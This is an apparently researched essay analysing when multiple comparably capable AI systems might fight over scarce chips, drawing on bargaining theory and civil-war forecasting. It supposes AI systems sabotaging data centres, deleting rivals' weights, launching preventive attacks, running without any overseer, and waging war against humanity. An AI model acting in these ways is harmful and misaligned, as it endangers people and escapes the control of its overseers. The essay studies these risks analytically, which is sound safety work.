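# When Many Comparably Capable AI Systems Would Fall into Violent Conflict

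## Why AI systems that would all lose by fighting might still fight

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and more and more of them now deal with other agents. A population of agents is multipolar when several have comparable power and none can impose its will on all the others. Most AI safety research looks at one system at a time, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong among many. Violence is one such risk. Why would agents in a multipolar population fight one another when none can expect an easy win?

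Suppose four AI systems of similar ability all want the same 100,000 AI chips, which are housed in a group of data centres. Two of the systems work for rival companies and one works for a government ministry. The fourth is still running after the start-up that launched it closed, and nobody controls it. Each system could use force by cutting the power, wrecking the cooling, wiping a rival's stored copies, or directing drones at a building. They could also split the chips, and it is hard to explain why they would ever fight instead.

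### What counts as violent conflict, and as civil war

Violent conflict means the organised use of force that injures people or destroys hardware, infrastructure or rival AI systems. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly different goals that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. Their definition includes wars, but also lawsuits and exhausted fisheries. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a closer definition, "large-scale, violent, sustained conflict", though it is about war between AI and people. Requiring the conflict to be sustained is probably too strict for AI systems, because a very short war that burned down a data centre would still be violent conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI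 conflict make a difference?*, a 2022 sequence of posts on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the range of human abilities), includes such a "flash war" between AI systems among its examples.

The human record that bears most on the question comes from civil wars. Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, counted about 122 of them between 1945 and 1999 and put the dead, conservatively, at 16.2 million. The 25 wars between states in the same period killed about 3.33 million in battle. Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, applied the same test for what belongs on the list:

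- The fighting sets agents of a state, or claimants to it, against organised non-state groups that want to take over the government, take power in a region, or change policy by force.
- It kills at least 1,000 people over its course, and at least 100 a year on average.
- At least 100 people die on each side. Fearon and Laitin added this rule to keep out massacres, where the victims have no organised means of resisting.

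A war on this list generally starts in the first year with 100 deaths. It ends with a military victory, wholesale demobilisation, or a truce or peace agreement followed by at least two years of peace.

The rule about deaths on both sides carries over to AI systems fairly well. If one system can delete the others without resistance, the event resembles a massacre, and the population was not multipolar. Most of the other rules have no AI equivalent. A system with good backups could lose ten thousand running copies and restore them all the same day, while losing a single set of weights (the learned numbers that make a model what it is) might permanently destroy another system. Nobody knows how to compare either loss with a human death, and a threshold of 1,000 human deaths would miss a fight that ruined a power grid but killed few people directly. The conflict also need not have a state on one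 side, since the four systems in the example are competing with each other for chips. Demobilisation is also a problem, because software can be reassembled faster than soldiers who have gone home.

Even human civil wars can be hard to date. Fearon notes that the Somali civil war could be said to begin in 1981, 1988 or 1991, depending on what counts as a single war. It seems safest to keep "civil war" for the human cases and use "violent conflict" for AI systems.

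### The bargain that fighting throws away

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) begins with the puzzle that "wars are costly but nonetheless wars recur." If both sides know that fighting will destroy something, both should prefer to agree on the likely result in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war and presents it in a model simple enough to work by hand.

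Take two of the four systems, A and B, and let the disputed chips be worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p* and B wins everything with probability 1 − *p*. Either way the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the chips. So

- A expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and
- B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

Suppose A is somewhat stronger, with *p* = 0.6, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the chips, so *d* = 0.2. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. These add up to 0.80 because fighting destroys the other 0.20. B will take any deal that leaves it more than 0.32, so A's share can go as high as 0.68. Every split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68, or between 48,000 and 68,000 chips, is better for both than fighting, and this interval is called the bargaining range.

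The bargaining range is exactly *d* wide, whatever the odds. With *p* = 0.9 it runs from 0.72 to 0.92, which is the same width as before. Relative strength determines where the range lies but not whether it exists, so in this model neither a balance of power nor an imbalance is dangerous in itself.

Discontent is not enough to cause a fight either. If A holds only 30,000 chips today, it would rather fight, for an expected 48,000, than keep what it has. But B can give A another 18,000 and keep 52,000, which is more than the 32,000 it could expect from fighting. As Powell shows, the side that makes the smallest acceptable concession keeps the whole saving from avoiding a fight, *d*, so it gains from conceding however large the concession has to be.

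Fearon's own version gives each side a separate cost, *c*A and *c*B, and the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. If two people dispute $100 and can each pay $20 for an even chance at all of it, fighting is worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. Fearon measures the costs against how much each side wants the prize, so a party that badly wants the chips has a small *c* even when the damage is large. Damage that a party doesn't care about does not enter its *c*. People who live near the data centres, or depend on the same power lines, might therefore suffer terribly in a fight where *c* is small for both systems.

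The result depends on three assumptions, none of which Fearon thinks especially strong. First, there is a true probability that one side would win, and both sides know that it exists even if they estimate it differently. Second, neither side prefers to gamble, so each values half the prize for certain at least as much as a coin toss for the whole. Third, they can divide the prize as finely as they like.

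Several familiar explanations of war fail given this arithmetic, including when they are applied to AI systems. The lack of an authority to stop two systems from fighting makes a fight possible, but it doesn't explain why they would choose one over a split of 55,000 chips for one and 45,000 for the other. Nor is it enough that each expects to gain more than it loses by fighting, because both would gain even more from a settlement. Even a rival's growing strength doesn't explain a fight unless there is a reason the rival can't prevent an attack by making concessions.

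### Why the parties might miss it

Fearon offers three explanations that do solve the puzzle. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other doesn't, and each has reason to bluff or conceal, so talking may not reveal which deals the other would accept. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A holds out for 0.48 and B for 0.56, and no division of the chips satisfies both. The second is the commitment problem. A settlement that both sides prefer to fighting can collapse because one of them would later gain by breaking it, as can happen when power is shifting fast. The third is an indivisible stake, which loses its value if shared. Fearon finds this explanation less compelling because parties can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell argues that it is really a commitment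 problem, because the loser of a lottery can still fight.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends the list with AI systems in mind. It keeps private information and commitment problems and adds miscoordination and conflict-prone preferences. The post, by Clifton, is the second in a Center on Long-Term Risk sequence by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni.

Clifton allows for miscoordination by dropping Fearon's assumption that the parties will find a good peaceful equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone) whenever one exists. Suppose A binds itself, before hearing from B, to accept nothing under 0.60, and B binds itself to accept nothing under 0.50. Each demand is reasonable, in that the other side would do better to accept it than to fight. But the commitments are incompatible because the demands add up to 1.10, more than there is to divide. Neither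 party needs to have lied or misjudged the other's strength for this to happen; it is enough for each to guess wrong about what the other will demand.

Conflict-prone preferences are goals or dispositions that make fighting less bad for the agent that has them. Clifton's examples include spite, a taste for risk, and a readiness to punish forever rather than accept a worse deal. In the model above, if A values each chip that B goes without as much as a chip of its own, fighting is worth 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.16 to A, and a peaceful share *x* is worth *x* − (1 − *x*). A then needs more than 0.58 instead of 0.48 to prefer peace, which halves the bargaining range. If B is equally spiteful, the range closes completely. Clifton thinks preferences that extreme are unlikely. Milder ones are the bigger worry, because when the range is narrow, it takes less bluffing, fewer broken promises or smaller clashes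 between demands to make a deal fail.

The argument that sufficiently clever AI systems would work something out addresses only about half of the listed causes of conflict. AI systems may be much better than governments at proving things to each other, for instance by letting a rival inspect a copy, and they may be able to build successors that are bound to keep a treaty. These abilities would help with private information and commitment problems. They would not remove spite, and the power to make binding commitments could make incompatible ones more common.

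### What mistakes and bad training add

Clifton argues informally that the list is complete apart from a few far-fetched cases, but only for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the action with the highest total. No existing system fits this idealisation, but it is useful because if agents that never blunder can still end up fighting, better reasoning alone won't guarantee peace.

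Fearon concedes that when human leaders disagree about who would win a war, the difficulty of working out the odds may matter more than military secrets. If leaders reasoned well about hidden strength, a stubborn opponent should make them less confident of winning, since stubbornness is evidence of strength. Fearon did not know of one clear case of a leader reasoning that way in a crisis. AI systems that disagree because each holds secret files could in principle swap them, but swapping would not help systems that reach different odds from the same files. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems sharing a base model may find it easier to predict one another, which would help somewhat, but rival developers' systems may not share one.

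Training can itself cause AI systems with the same goal to fail to coordinate. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues used two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model, as drivers who had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. The trained pair failed to clear the way in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies, even though each copy's training was sensible on its own. The experimenters deliberately chose conflicting conventions, so the results don't show how often ordinary training would produce such a conflict.

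Training might also create conflict-prone preferences. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to its opponents, an agent can get ahead by lowering its opponents' scores. Clifton compares this to the evolutionary pressures that biologists think can favour spite. A system might also learn such preferences from human behaviour. People in negotiations often assume that whatever the other side gains they must lose, and a model that learned from their choices could mistake this error for real malice and copy it. Present-day models can choose badly in games of this kind. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that 65% of two-agent games ended in simulated war, although both players ranked mutual restraint above mutual attack.

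Intent alignment, which means that an AI system is trying to do what its overseers want, would remove some of these causes of conflict. A spiteful system whose owners never wanted spite is misaligned by definition. But three of the four systems in the data-centre example have overseers with opposed interests, and Hammond and colleagues say that aligning agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict when those actors' interests diverge. An agent that does what its owner wants can still take on the owner's disputes, secrets and reasons to break a deal.

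Someone assessing the risk of conflict in a particular population of AI systems can consider the causes in order. They can start with how fast relative power is shifting, then look at what each system can hide about its strength and willingness to fight, whether the parties can divide what they want, and who, if anyone, would punish a party that broke an agreement. Next come the number of parties and any demands to which they have already bound themselves. If fighting still looks possible, the assessor can estimate how long it would last, and only then ask which alignment or governance measures would change the answers.

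## How far civil war research can guide a judgement about AI systems

Political scientists and economists have spent decades trying to work out which countries will have civil wars. Nobody has comparable records of AI systems fighting. Some of the findings about humans also apply to AI systems, but they usually have to be adapted first. Attempts to forecast civil wars also show roughly how much anyone assessing AI systems can hope to foresee.

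### What predicts the start of a civil war

Researchers usually list every country in every year, mark the years in which a civil war began, and look for what those years have in common. Fearon and Laitin did this for 161 countries from 1945 to 1999. The published article reports 127 civil wars, so a new war began in about 2% of the 6,610 country-years. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a country changes the odds of a war when the other features stay fixed.

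Poverty stood out. A country with $1,000 less income per head, in 1985 dollars, had 41% higher odds of a war starting in a given year. Over a decade, that means an 18% chance of war for a country at the tenth percentile of income, 11% at the median and 1% at the ninetieth percentile. Several other features mattered too:

- In a state's first two years of independence, the odds of war were more than five times as high as in other years.
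- An otherwise typical country that earned at least a third of its export revenue from fossil fuels had a 21% risk over ten years, compared with 10% for one that did not.
- If half the country was mountainous, the ten-year risk was 13.2%, compared with 6.5% for a country with no mountains.
- Countries with large populations had a 16.4% risk and countries with small ones 6.4%.
- A recent upheaval in how the country was governed raised the odds in a given year by 67%.

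Once Fearon and Laitin controlled for income, ethnic and religious diversity had no clear effect on whether civil war broke out. Democracy, income inequality, and discrimination against minority languages and religions had no clear effect either. They explain this by arguing that most of these wars were insurgencies, in which small, lightly armed bands fight from rural bases. The rebels often number only in the hundreds or low thousands, and even a mediocre army could destroy them if it knew who and where they were. Fearon and Laitin therefore treat low income mainly as a sign of a state too weak to find its rebels. Mountains help rebels hide, and a new state is weaker because it has just lost the backing of the empire that used to run it.

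Foreign support for a government may lower the risk of civil war. Until the late 1980s, France offered immediate military support to friendly rulers in its former colonies south of the Sahara. Those countries had 0.65 new wars per 100 country-years before 1990, while the rest of sub-Saharan Africa had 2.4. Only three wars began in the former French colonies, so the estimate is uncertain.

Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, focused more on whether rebels could afford to fight. They identified 79 wars between 1960 and 1999, but their main model, which covers 688 five-year periods, includes only 46 of these because of missing data. When every variable is at its average, the model estimates about an 11.5% risk of a civil war starting within five years. The risk is 22% for a country whose exports of primary commodities, such as oil, timber and crops, equal a third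 of its national income, and 1% for a country with no such exports. Above a third, the risk falls, possibly because the government becomes rich enough to make rebellion hopeless.

The risk of another civil war is about 32% immediately after one ends, and it falls by roughly one percentage point for each year of peace. Economic growth and secondary schooling for boys lower the risk. Collier and Hoeffler suggest this is because they give potential recruits more to lose by joining. They point to the Russian civil war, in which peasant soldiers deserted ten times as often in summer as in winter because the harvest made their labour at home more valuable.

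The commodity result has not held up well. Fearon and Laitin found no such effect in their own data. In *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, Fearon showed that minor changes to the sample, or to how researchers fill in missing values, undermine it even in Collier and Hoeffler's data. The link with oil is more robust. Fearon suggests that it exists because oil producers tend to have weaker states than other countries at the same income, and because oil gives people more reason to fight for control of the state or a region. He doubts that it exists because oil gives rebels an easy source of money.

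Grievances may matter more than these studies suggest, because national averages can miss what happens to a particular group. The Ethnic Power Relations data set follows ethnic groups from 1946 to 2005 and records how much executive power each held, as judged with the help of nearly a hundred country experts. Rebellions began in the name of excluded groups in 0.66% of group-years, compared with 0.23% for groups in power. A group that had lost power in the previous two years was about five times as likely to enter a conflict as one represented in government. Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) found that excluding large parts of a state's population on ethnic grounds made armed rebellion more likely, but that diversity did not make states more prone to conflict.

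Researchers have proposed so many causes of civil war that a result can depend on which other variables a study includes. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Empirical Results on Civil War Onset*, Hegre and Sambanis (2006) tested 88 variables while varying the controls. Low income, a large population, slow growth, recent political instability and rough terrain remained associated with civil war onset, but several other published results did not hold up. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl repeated several studies with a new list of wars and found that some important results also depended heavily on how wars were coded.

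Even the strong correlation between low income and civil war does not establish that poverty causes war. Blattman and Miguel (2010) warn in *Civil War*, a review of the field, that causation may also run the other way, since wars damage economies.

### Why good predictors make poor forecasts

A variable is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce so strong an association. A significant variable can still be little help in predicting which country is about to have a war. For instance, a country at the tenth percentile of income has a far higher risk than a rich one, but still has an 82% chance of avoiding a new war during the decade.

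In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) compared the statistical significance of each variable in Fearon and Laitin's and Collier and Hoeffler's models with how much it improved prediction. They concluded that the traditional focus on significance could badly mislead. They argued that without tests on fresh data, researchers could say little beyond the broad statement that income and population matter.

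In *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction*, Ward and colleagues (2013) treat prediction as one gold standard for developing models of conflict. Their model makes monthly forecasts up to six months ahead and accounts for each country's social and geographical setting. They report that it reproduced ten years of past data with high accuracy and that its forecasts were about as accurate. But a model can score well overall and still miss outbreaks, because in most countries most months pass without one.

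Forecasts can be good at identifying places at risk of civil war. *Can We Predict Civil War?*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes forecasts for 2010–2018 that distinguished fairly well between countries with and without civil wars. False positives came to 0.6% or 3.5%, depending on the threshold for counting a conflict. The model also identified most of the smaller conflicts that later killed more than 1,000 people in a year, such as those in Niger and the Central African Republic. It was less successful at predicting when a war would break out.

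It is unclear how much a better theory would improve forecasts. Blair and Sambanis argued that a model based on theory forecast the onset of civil war better than several alternatives. *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* (Beger, Morgan and Ward, 2021) found several important mistakes in that comparison.

Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that some of this failure is unavoidable. He writes about wars between states and starts from Fearon's point that two sides can build anything they both know into a settlement. The sides must therefore have been unsure about whatever tips a dispute into war, and a researcher who knows no more than they do will be unsure about it too. The same uncertainty must also be present in disputes that end peacefully, because if it always led to war, the sides would see the war coming and settle. Gartzke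 thinks researchers might learn to predict crises but would do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars.

The argument depends on treating commitment problems as a minor cause. Gartzke reasons that if two sides can foresee how a preventive war will end, they can agree on that ending beforehand. The exception is a war that continues until one side physically cannot fight, which Gartzke expects to be rare because it is so destructive. But Gartzke notes that commitment problems seem more prominent in civil wars. If shifts in power often cause conflict between AI systems, some of the danger should be visible in advance, since a rival's next chip delivery may be on a published schedule.

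A researcher could also get around Gartzke's argument by knowing more than the participants. Nobody could do this with two governments in a crisis, but an auditor who could read two AI systems' records and run tests on copies of both might know more about each system than its rival did. If the auditor then forecast a conflict and shared the forecast with both systems, they might settle, which would make the forecast wrong.

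Without an auditor like that, an assessor can probably hope to identify a population of AI systems that is at risk, but not to predict the week fighting would begin. van der Maat (2018) complains that the civil war literature has reached the deeply unsatisfactory conclusion that where civil war can happen, it eventually will. That conclusion is too strong to apply to AI systems, because most poor countries get through most decades without a new war.

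### What the predictors leave out

None of these predictors is itself one of Fearon's causes of war. In Powell's bargaining model, a weak government should make larger concessions and keep the peace, so weakness explains how rebels could fight but not why the government failed to buy them off.

The same data fit several ways of completing the explanation. A weak government may be unable to convince the rebels that it will honour a deal once they disarm. It may not know how strong the rebels are. Its commanders may not want peace, because some states, as Fearon and Laitin describe, in effect pay their soldiers by letting them loot. Or the rebels may earn so much during the fighting that they hardly feel their losses, as Collier and Hoeffler believe some do.

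The high risk of civil war in newly independent states is just as ambiguous. The departing empire may have been the only outsider able to enforce a bargain. One group may expect to lose power as the new state consolidates, and so fight while it can. Or nobody may know how good the new army is. Someone assessing AI systems would need a different check for each explanation, and knowing that new states have five times the odds of civil war doesn't help to choose among them.

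Researchers rely on proxies because they can rarely observe the causes themselves. No data set records a rebel leader's private estimate of the chances of winning, or the offers that nobody made because nobody would have believed them. Blattman and Miguel note that commitment problems are among the leading rational explanations of civil war, yet researchers have barely tested them. Collier and Hoeffler admit that they cannot observe motives, so they cannot tell greedy rebels from rebels with mistaken grievances in their data. *The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics*, a critique of their work, objects that they look for the causes of civil war without studying civil wars.

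The causes of conflict may be easier to measure in AI systems. An experimenter can ask two agents to estimate who would win, run the same negotiation a hundred times, and then run it again after revealing one side's strength. An agent's stated estimate may not be what drives its behaviour, but this evidence is still much closer to the causes of conflict than national income is.

### Which predictors carry over

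Most of the factors that predict civil war among humans help a weak side survive against a much stronger one. In a multipolar population of AI systems, no system is that much stronger than the rest, so even a close analogue of one of these factors may have a different effect. For example, mountains make civil war more likely because they let rebels escape a superior army. Hidden backups would similarly let an AI system go on fighting after it lost its main data centre, which could lengthen a conflict. But they would also make the system harder to eliminate in a surprise attack, so a rival would have less reason to try one.

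The ratings in the table depend on whether the reason a measure predicts human wars would still apply to software. They are judgements, since nobody has data on AI conflicts to test them against.

| Human measure | Possible AI counterpart | Strength of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Low income per head | Overseers or hosting companies too weak to detect and stop an attack | Moderate for weak policing. None for cheap recruits, because a system can copy itself. |
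| Mountainous terrain | Computers on which a system can run or store copies unseen | Weak to moderate. Hiding may prolong a fight but discourage a first strike. |
| First two years of independence | A system whose developer or host has just withdrawn | Fairly strong. The old enforcer has gone and nobody has tested the system's strength. |
| Recent political instability | A sudden change in who runs the systems or allocates chips | Moderate. Old agreements may lapse before anyone replaces them. |
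| Oil exports | Chips, money or model weights that a winner could seize and use | Moderate as a prize, weak as a source of funds for fighting. |
| Exclusion from power | No say in how the parties share hardware | Weak. Much of the human effect may come from resentment and ethnic politics. |
| Recent loss of power | A recent cut in a system's access or hardware | Moderate, if the system expects further cuts. |
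| Recent civil war | Attack tools and stolen access left over from an earlier fight | Moderate, until the victims repair the weaknesses. |
| Large population | Many agents or running copies | Weak. A million copies may act as one party. |
| Ethnic diversity | Systems built on different base models | Drop it. Diversity alone has no clear effect in the human data. |

Income and terrain are among the best-supported predictors of civil war, but neither applies literally to AI systems. A system might be safer if its host notices when it probes a rival's network and can shut it down, but not simply because the company that owns it is rich. If an assessor can't explain what role income or terrain would play in a given case, it is better to leave that factor out.

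This reading suggests that, of the four systems competing for the 100,000 chips, the one whose start-up closed deserves the most attention. It resembles a newly independent state because whoever used to restrain it has gone and the other three systems may not know what it can do. However, a single analogy is weak evidence.

The nearest human parallel to the whole group of four is probably infighting between groups that already share power. Wimmer and colleagues found that the risk of such infighting rises when many competing elites share power in a divided state. The Ethnic Power Relations data set contains only 27 conflicts that groups in power started. Among those groups, the risk again rose after a recent loss of power, and it also rose when a junior partner represented more people than a senior one. National income had no clear effect. A real effect could easily go unnoticed in 27 cases,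 but this is another reason not to rely on income when the parties have comparable power.

### What AI systems can do that governments cannot

AI systems may be able to make exact copies of themselves, let rivals examine those copies, rewrite their own goals, and merge with their enemies into a single actor. No government can do any of this. These abilities are the best argument that sufficiently capable systems would not fight.

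If systems A and B disagree about who would win a fight, each could let the other test a copy of it, perhaps on condition that the tester revealed only what mattered to the bargain. If B fears that A will break the deal next year, A could modify itself so that it would keep its word. Or the two could build one successor that valued both systems' goals in agreed proportions, then hand the chips over to it. Neither would remain as a separate party that could grow stronger and demand more. Merging would also help with a stake that they could not divide, since the successor could own all of it. According to this argument, agents clever enough to be dangerous to each other should also be able to find an arrangement of this kind.

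This argument is more serious than a general hope that intelligence brings peace, because it covers how each obstacle to a settlement might disappear. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni give three replies to it in their sequence for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

One is that AI systems may come under pressure early in their development, before they can do any of this. If A learns that B will receive 50,000 more chips next month, it doesn't help A much to know that a reliable way to inspect copies will exist in a year. Companies and governments in a race might also put systems in charge of important disputes before those systems are ready.

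Systems could also gain these abilities in a dangerous order, since an ability that would help keep the peace alongside another may be dangerous alone. A system might learn to disable a data centre long before it could prove to a rival that it did not intend to. It might also learn to bind itself to a demand before it could see what demands other systems had bound themselves to, which would make incompatible commitments more likely than if it had learned neither skill.

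The last reply concerns limits on computation. Even a very capable agent can't work through every possible deal and every response to it, and checking that a rival's copy contains no hidden instructions may be harder still. How much this matters depends on the cost of fighting. In the model where fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, suppose that A's and B's estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1 + *g*, so that *g* measures their combined overconfidence. A deal is still possible as long as

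(1 − *d*)(1 + *g*) ≤ 1, or *g* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*).

If fighting destroys a fifth of the chips, the two systems can be overconfident about winning by a combined 25 percentage points and still find a split that both prefer to war. If it destroys only 2%, they can be overconfident by only about 2 points. Rough calculation is good enough when war is very destructive, so this reply is strongest when systems expect a quick fight that destroys little.

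The first two replies are mainly about timing. If they are right, the period before AI systems mature may be dangerous, but mature systems might still nearly always settle. The reply about the order of abilities seems the hardest to dismiss, because an attack requires only one capable side, while inspection and merging require both sides to be able and willing. Ownership is also an obstacle that better technology will not remove. Three of the four systems have owners, and a company or ministry may refuse to let a rival inspect a copy of its system, let alone merge with it.

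### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory of war to AI. Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. The last condition serves much the same purpose as multipolarity. A far weaker system would pose little risk, and a far stronger one would have little need to bargain with people.

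Goldstein argues that AI systems might be able to organise a war even though they have no government. They might build one gradually, starting with strikes against the companies that use them and moving on to pooled funds, shared police forces and taxes. They might also fight without one, as guerrillas in a civil war inside an existing state, particularly if that state is weak. The lack of a government matters less in a war between AI systems, because each of the three systems with owners already has an organisation behind it, and a single system running thousands of copies can be a party by itself.

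Goldstein argues that three causes of war would be especially strong between AI and humanity.

**Information failures.** People find AI capabilities hard to measure and AI systems hard to interpret. The weapons would be new, and people and AI systems might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Much of this also applies between AI systems, since none would have a record of past AI wars from which to judge its chances. Systems that share a base model should differ less in how they read the evidence.

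**Power shifts.** Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster still if systems improve themselves. People would then struggle to strike a lasting bargain with AI systems, because its terms would soon be out of date. This argument applies almost unchanged to conflict between AI systems, where the problem could be worse. In Goldstein's case, one side grows much faster than the other and everyone knows which. Among four AI systems, any of them might make the next jump, so the strongest could soon become the weakest.

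**Missing focal points.** A focal point is an obvious place to draw a line, which each side expects the other to recognise. Human armies can limit a war by sparing cities or civilians, or by staying within a border. Goldstein worries that AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory of their own, so humans would have nothing to spare in return if an AI system spared theirs. AI systems fighting one another would not have this asymmetry. They might agree to leave each other's last backup alone, for example, since each would have one to lose. But a limit that suits both systems need not protect people, since the systems may have no civilians of their own to bargain for.

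For the same reasons, some of Goldstein's remedies carry over to conflict between AI systems better than others. Better measurement of capabilities would help in both settings. Making AI systems more like humans is meant to give humans and AI systems common ground, but between AI systems, their similarity to one another would matter instead. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems territory or a place in democratic institutions. Institutions might give AI systems a peaceful way to settle disputes with each other, but territory would be one more thing to fight over. A cap on capability growth would also slow power shifts between AI systems, provided that it applied to all of them. If only one were capped, it would fall behind the rest and have a reason to attack while it still could.

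## Checking how fast relative power is shifting

An AI system that expects to be weaker next year has a reason to attack this year, even if its rival offers good terms now. This is called a preventive attack, and it comes from a commitment problem, because the rival will gain by going back on those terms once it is stronger. Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be before peace breaks down, and an assessor can compare that threshold with the shift they expect.

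### What a rising system can promise

Suppose A and B divide the use of the 100,000 chips in monthly rounds, and neither can commit to a division for later months. If they fight, the winner keeps whatever survives. A is the rising party. Its chance of winning is *p* this round and will be *p* + Δ from the next round on, so Δ is the power shift.

Let *w* be the weight each system gives to the next round relative to this one. If a round lasts a month and *w* = 0.95, using a chip next month is worth 95% as much as using it this month. If all present and future use of the chips is worth 1 in total, this round's use is worth 1 − *w* and all later use is worth *w*.

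By fighting now, B can secure

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

A has to offer at least that much to keep the peace. It can give B all of this round's use, worth 1 − *w*. What it can promise for later is limited, because from the next round on A could take (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) of the remaining value by force. B won't believe any promise that leaves A with less than that. The most A can credibly offer is therefore

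(1 − *w*) + *w*[1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*)].

B attacks if fighting is worth more to it than this offer. When both systems are patient, *w* is close to 1 and this round hardly counts, so the condition reduces to

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is the increase in what A could take by force. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the value the two would save by not fighting. Peace fails when the shift in a single round is larger than the surplus. This can happen even if neither system is mistaken about anything. B may know that both would do better under a fair long-term deal, but also that A would break it.

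### How large a shift is too large

The condition can also be written as Δ > *d*/(1 − *d*). If fighting destroys a tenth of the value, the threshold is about 0.11.

Suppose A and B start with even odds and A's chance of winning jumps by 0.3 in one step. B can get 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 by fighting now. Next round A could take 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 by force, leaving B at most 0.28, so B attacks. If A's chance rises by only 0.05, A could take 0.495 next round, leaving B up to 0.505. Since that is more than the 0.45 B can get by fighting now, B has no reason to attack yet. Six steps of 0.05 add up to the same 0.3, but no single step is large enough to make B attack.

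Whether six small steps prevent a fight depends on how long they take. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* describes the condition as sufficient for fighting, so a shift that falls short of it may still lead to a fight. B can see all six steps coming and ends up with at most 0.28 of the chips' use however gradual they are, so slower steps help B only because it can use the chips in the meantime.

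If *w* = 0.95, B could have all the chips for six rounds and 28% of the value after that. This deal is worth about 0.47 to B, slightly more than the 0.45 it would get from fighting, and A also prefers waiting to fighting. If *w* = 0.99, the six rounds count for much less, so the same deal is worth only 0.32 to B, and B attacks at once. To prevent this, the shift in power would have to take at least 27 rounds.

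AI systems can't escape the problem by bargaining more often. If two systems renegotiated every second, the shift in power per round, Δ, would be tiny, but so would the value of using the chips for that second. An assessor should therefore also compare the whole foreseeable shift with how far ahead the parties look. If a system values next year's chips at 90% of this year's, a rival's move from 0.5 to 0.8 would have to take a little over two and a half years to avoid the problem.

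A system that expects its developer to retire it within months may have less reason for a preventive attack, because it would not be around for most of the decline in its relative power. Its owner may still plan much further ahead.

The destruction caused by fighting limits this danger. If fighting would destroy more than a third of the value at stake, one of two equally powerful systems does better by keeping the peace, even if it is certain to lose any fight next round.

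Powell concedes that the required shift looks very large, and suggests that such shifts may be uncommon because parties partly choose how much power they have. A party that sees itself falling behind can spend more on weapons. B might rent more chips or move staff from products to security, but it can't respond this way if its chip supplier has sold out or its government has cut its budget.

A's current wealth also limits what it can give B now. Powell connects this to Acemoglu and Robinson's work on coups. When times are bad, even a tax rate of zero may not be enough to buy off a rich elite that could seize power. The elite also knows that the government will raise taxes once the danger of a coup has passed. Credit or outside aid can ease the problem. In the AI case, a rising system that could borrow chips could give more up front.

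### When one of two equals doubles

Uneven growth in capability could produce such a shift. Suppose each system's chance of winning equals its share of their total capability, so two equals start at 0.50. If A doubles and B stays the same, A has two thirds of the total and its chance rises to 0.67. Expecting this, B prefers to attack before A doubles if fighting would destroy less than about 14% of the value. If both double, their chances stay at 0.50.

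The same doubling matters less when the two systems are far apart in capability. A system with 80% of their combined capability raises its chance of winning only from 0.80 to 0.89 by doubling its own. The odds are therefore especially sensitive to uneven growth in a multipolar population, where systems are comparably capable.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. In METR's original plot, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities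 were still growing exponentially.

If A's fighting power doubled every four months while B's stayed the same, A's chance of winning would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 in four months and to 0.80 in eight. But if B's power grew at the same rate, four months behind A's, B would always have a third of their combined power and the odds would not change. If the two were equal, a one-month setback to one would lower its chance of winning by about 0.04, which is enough to motivate a preventive attack only if fighting would destroy less than about 4% of what is at stake.

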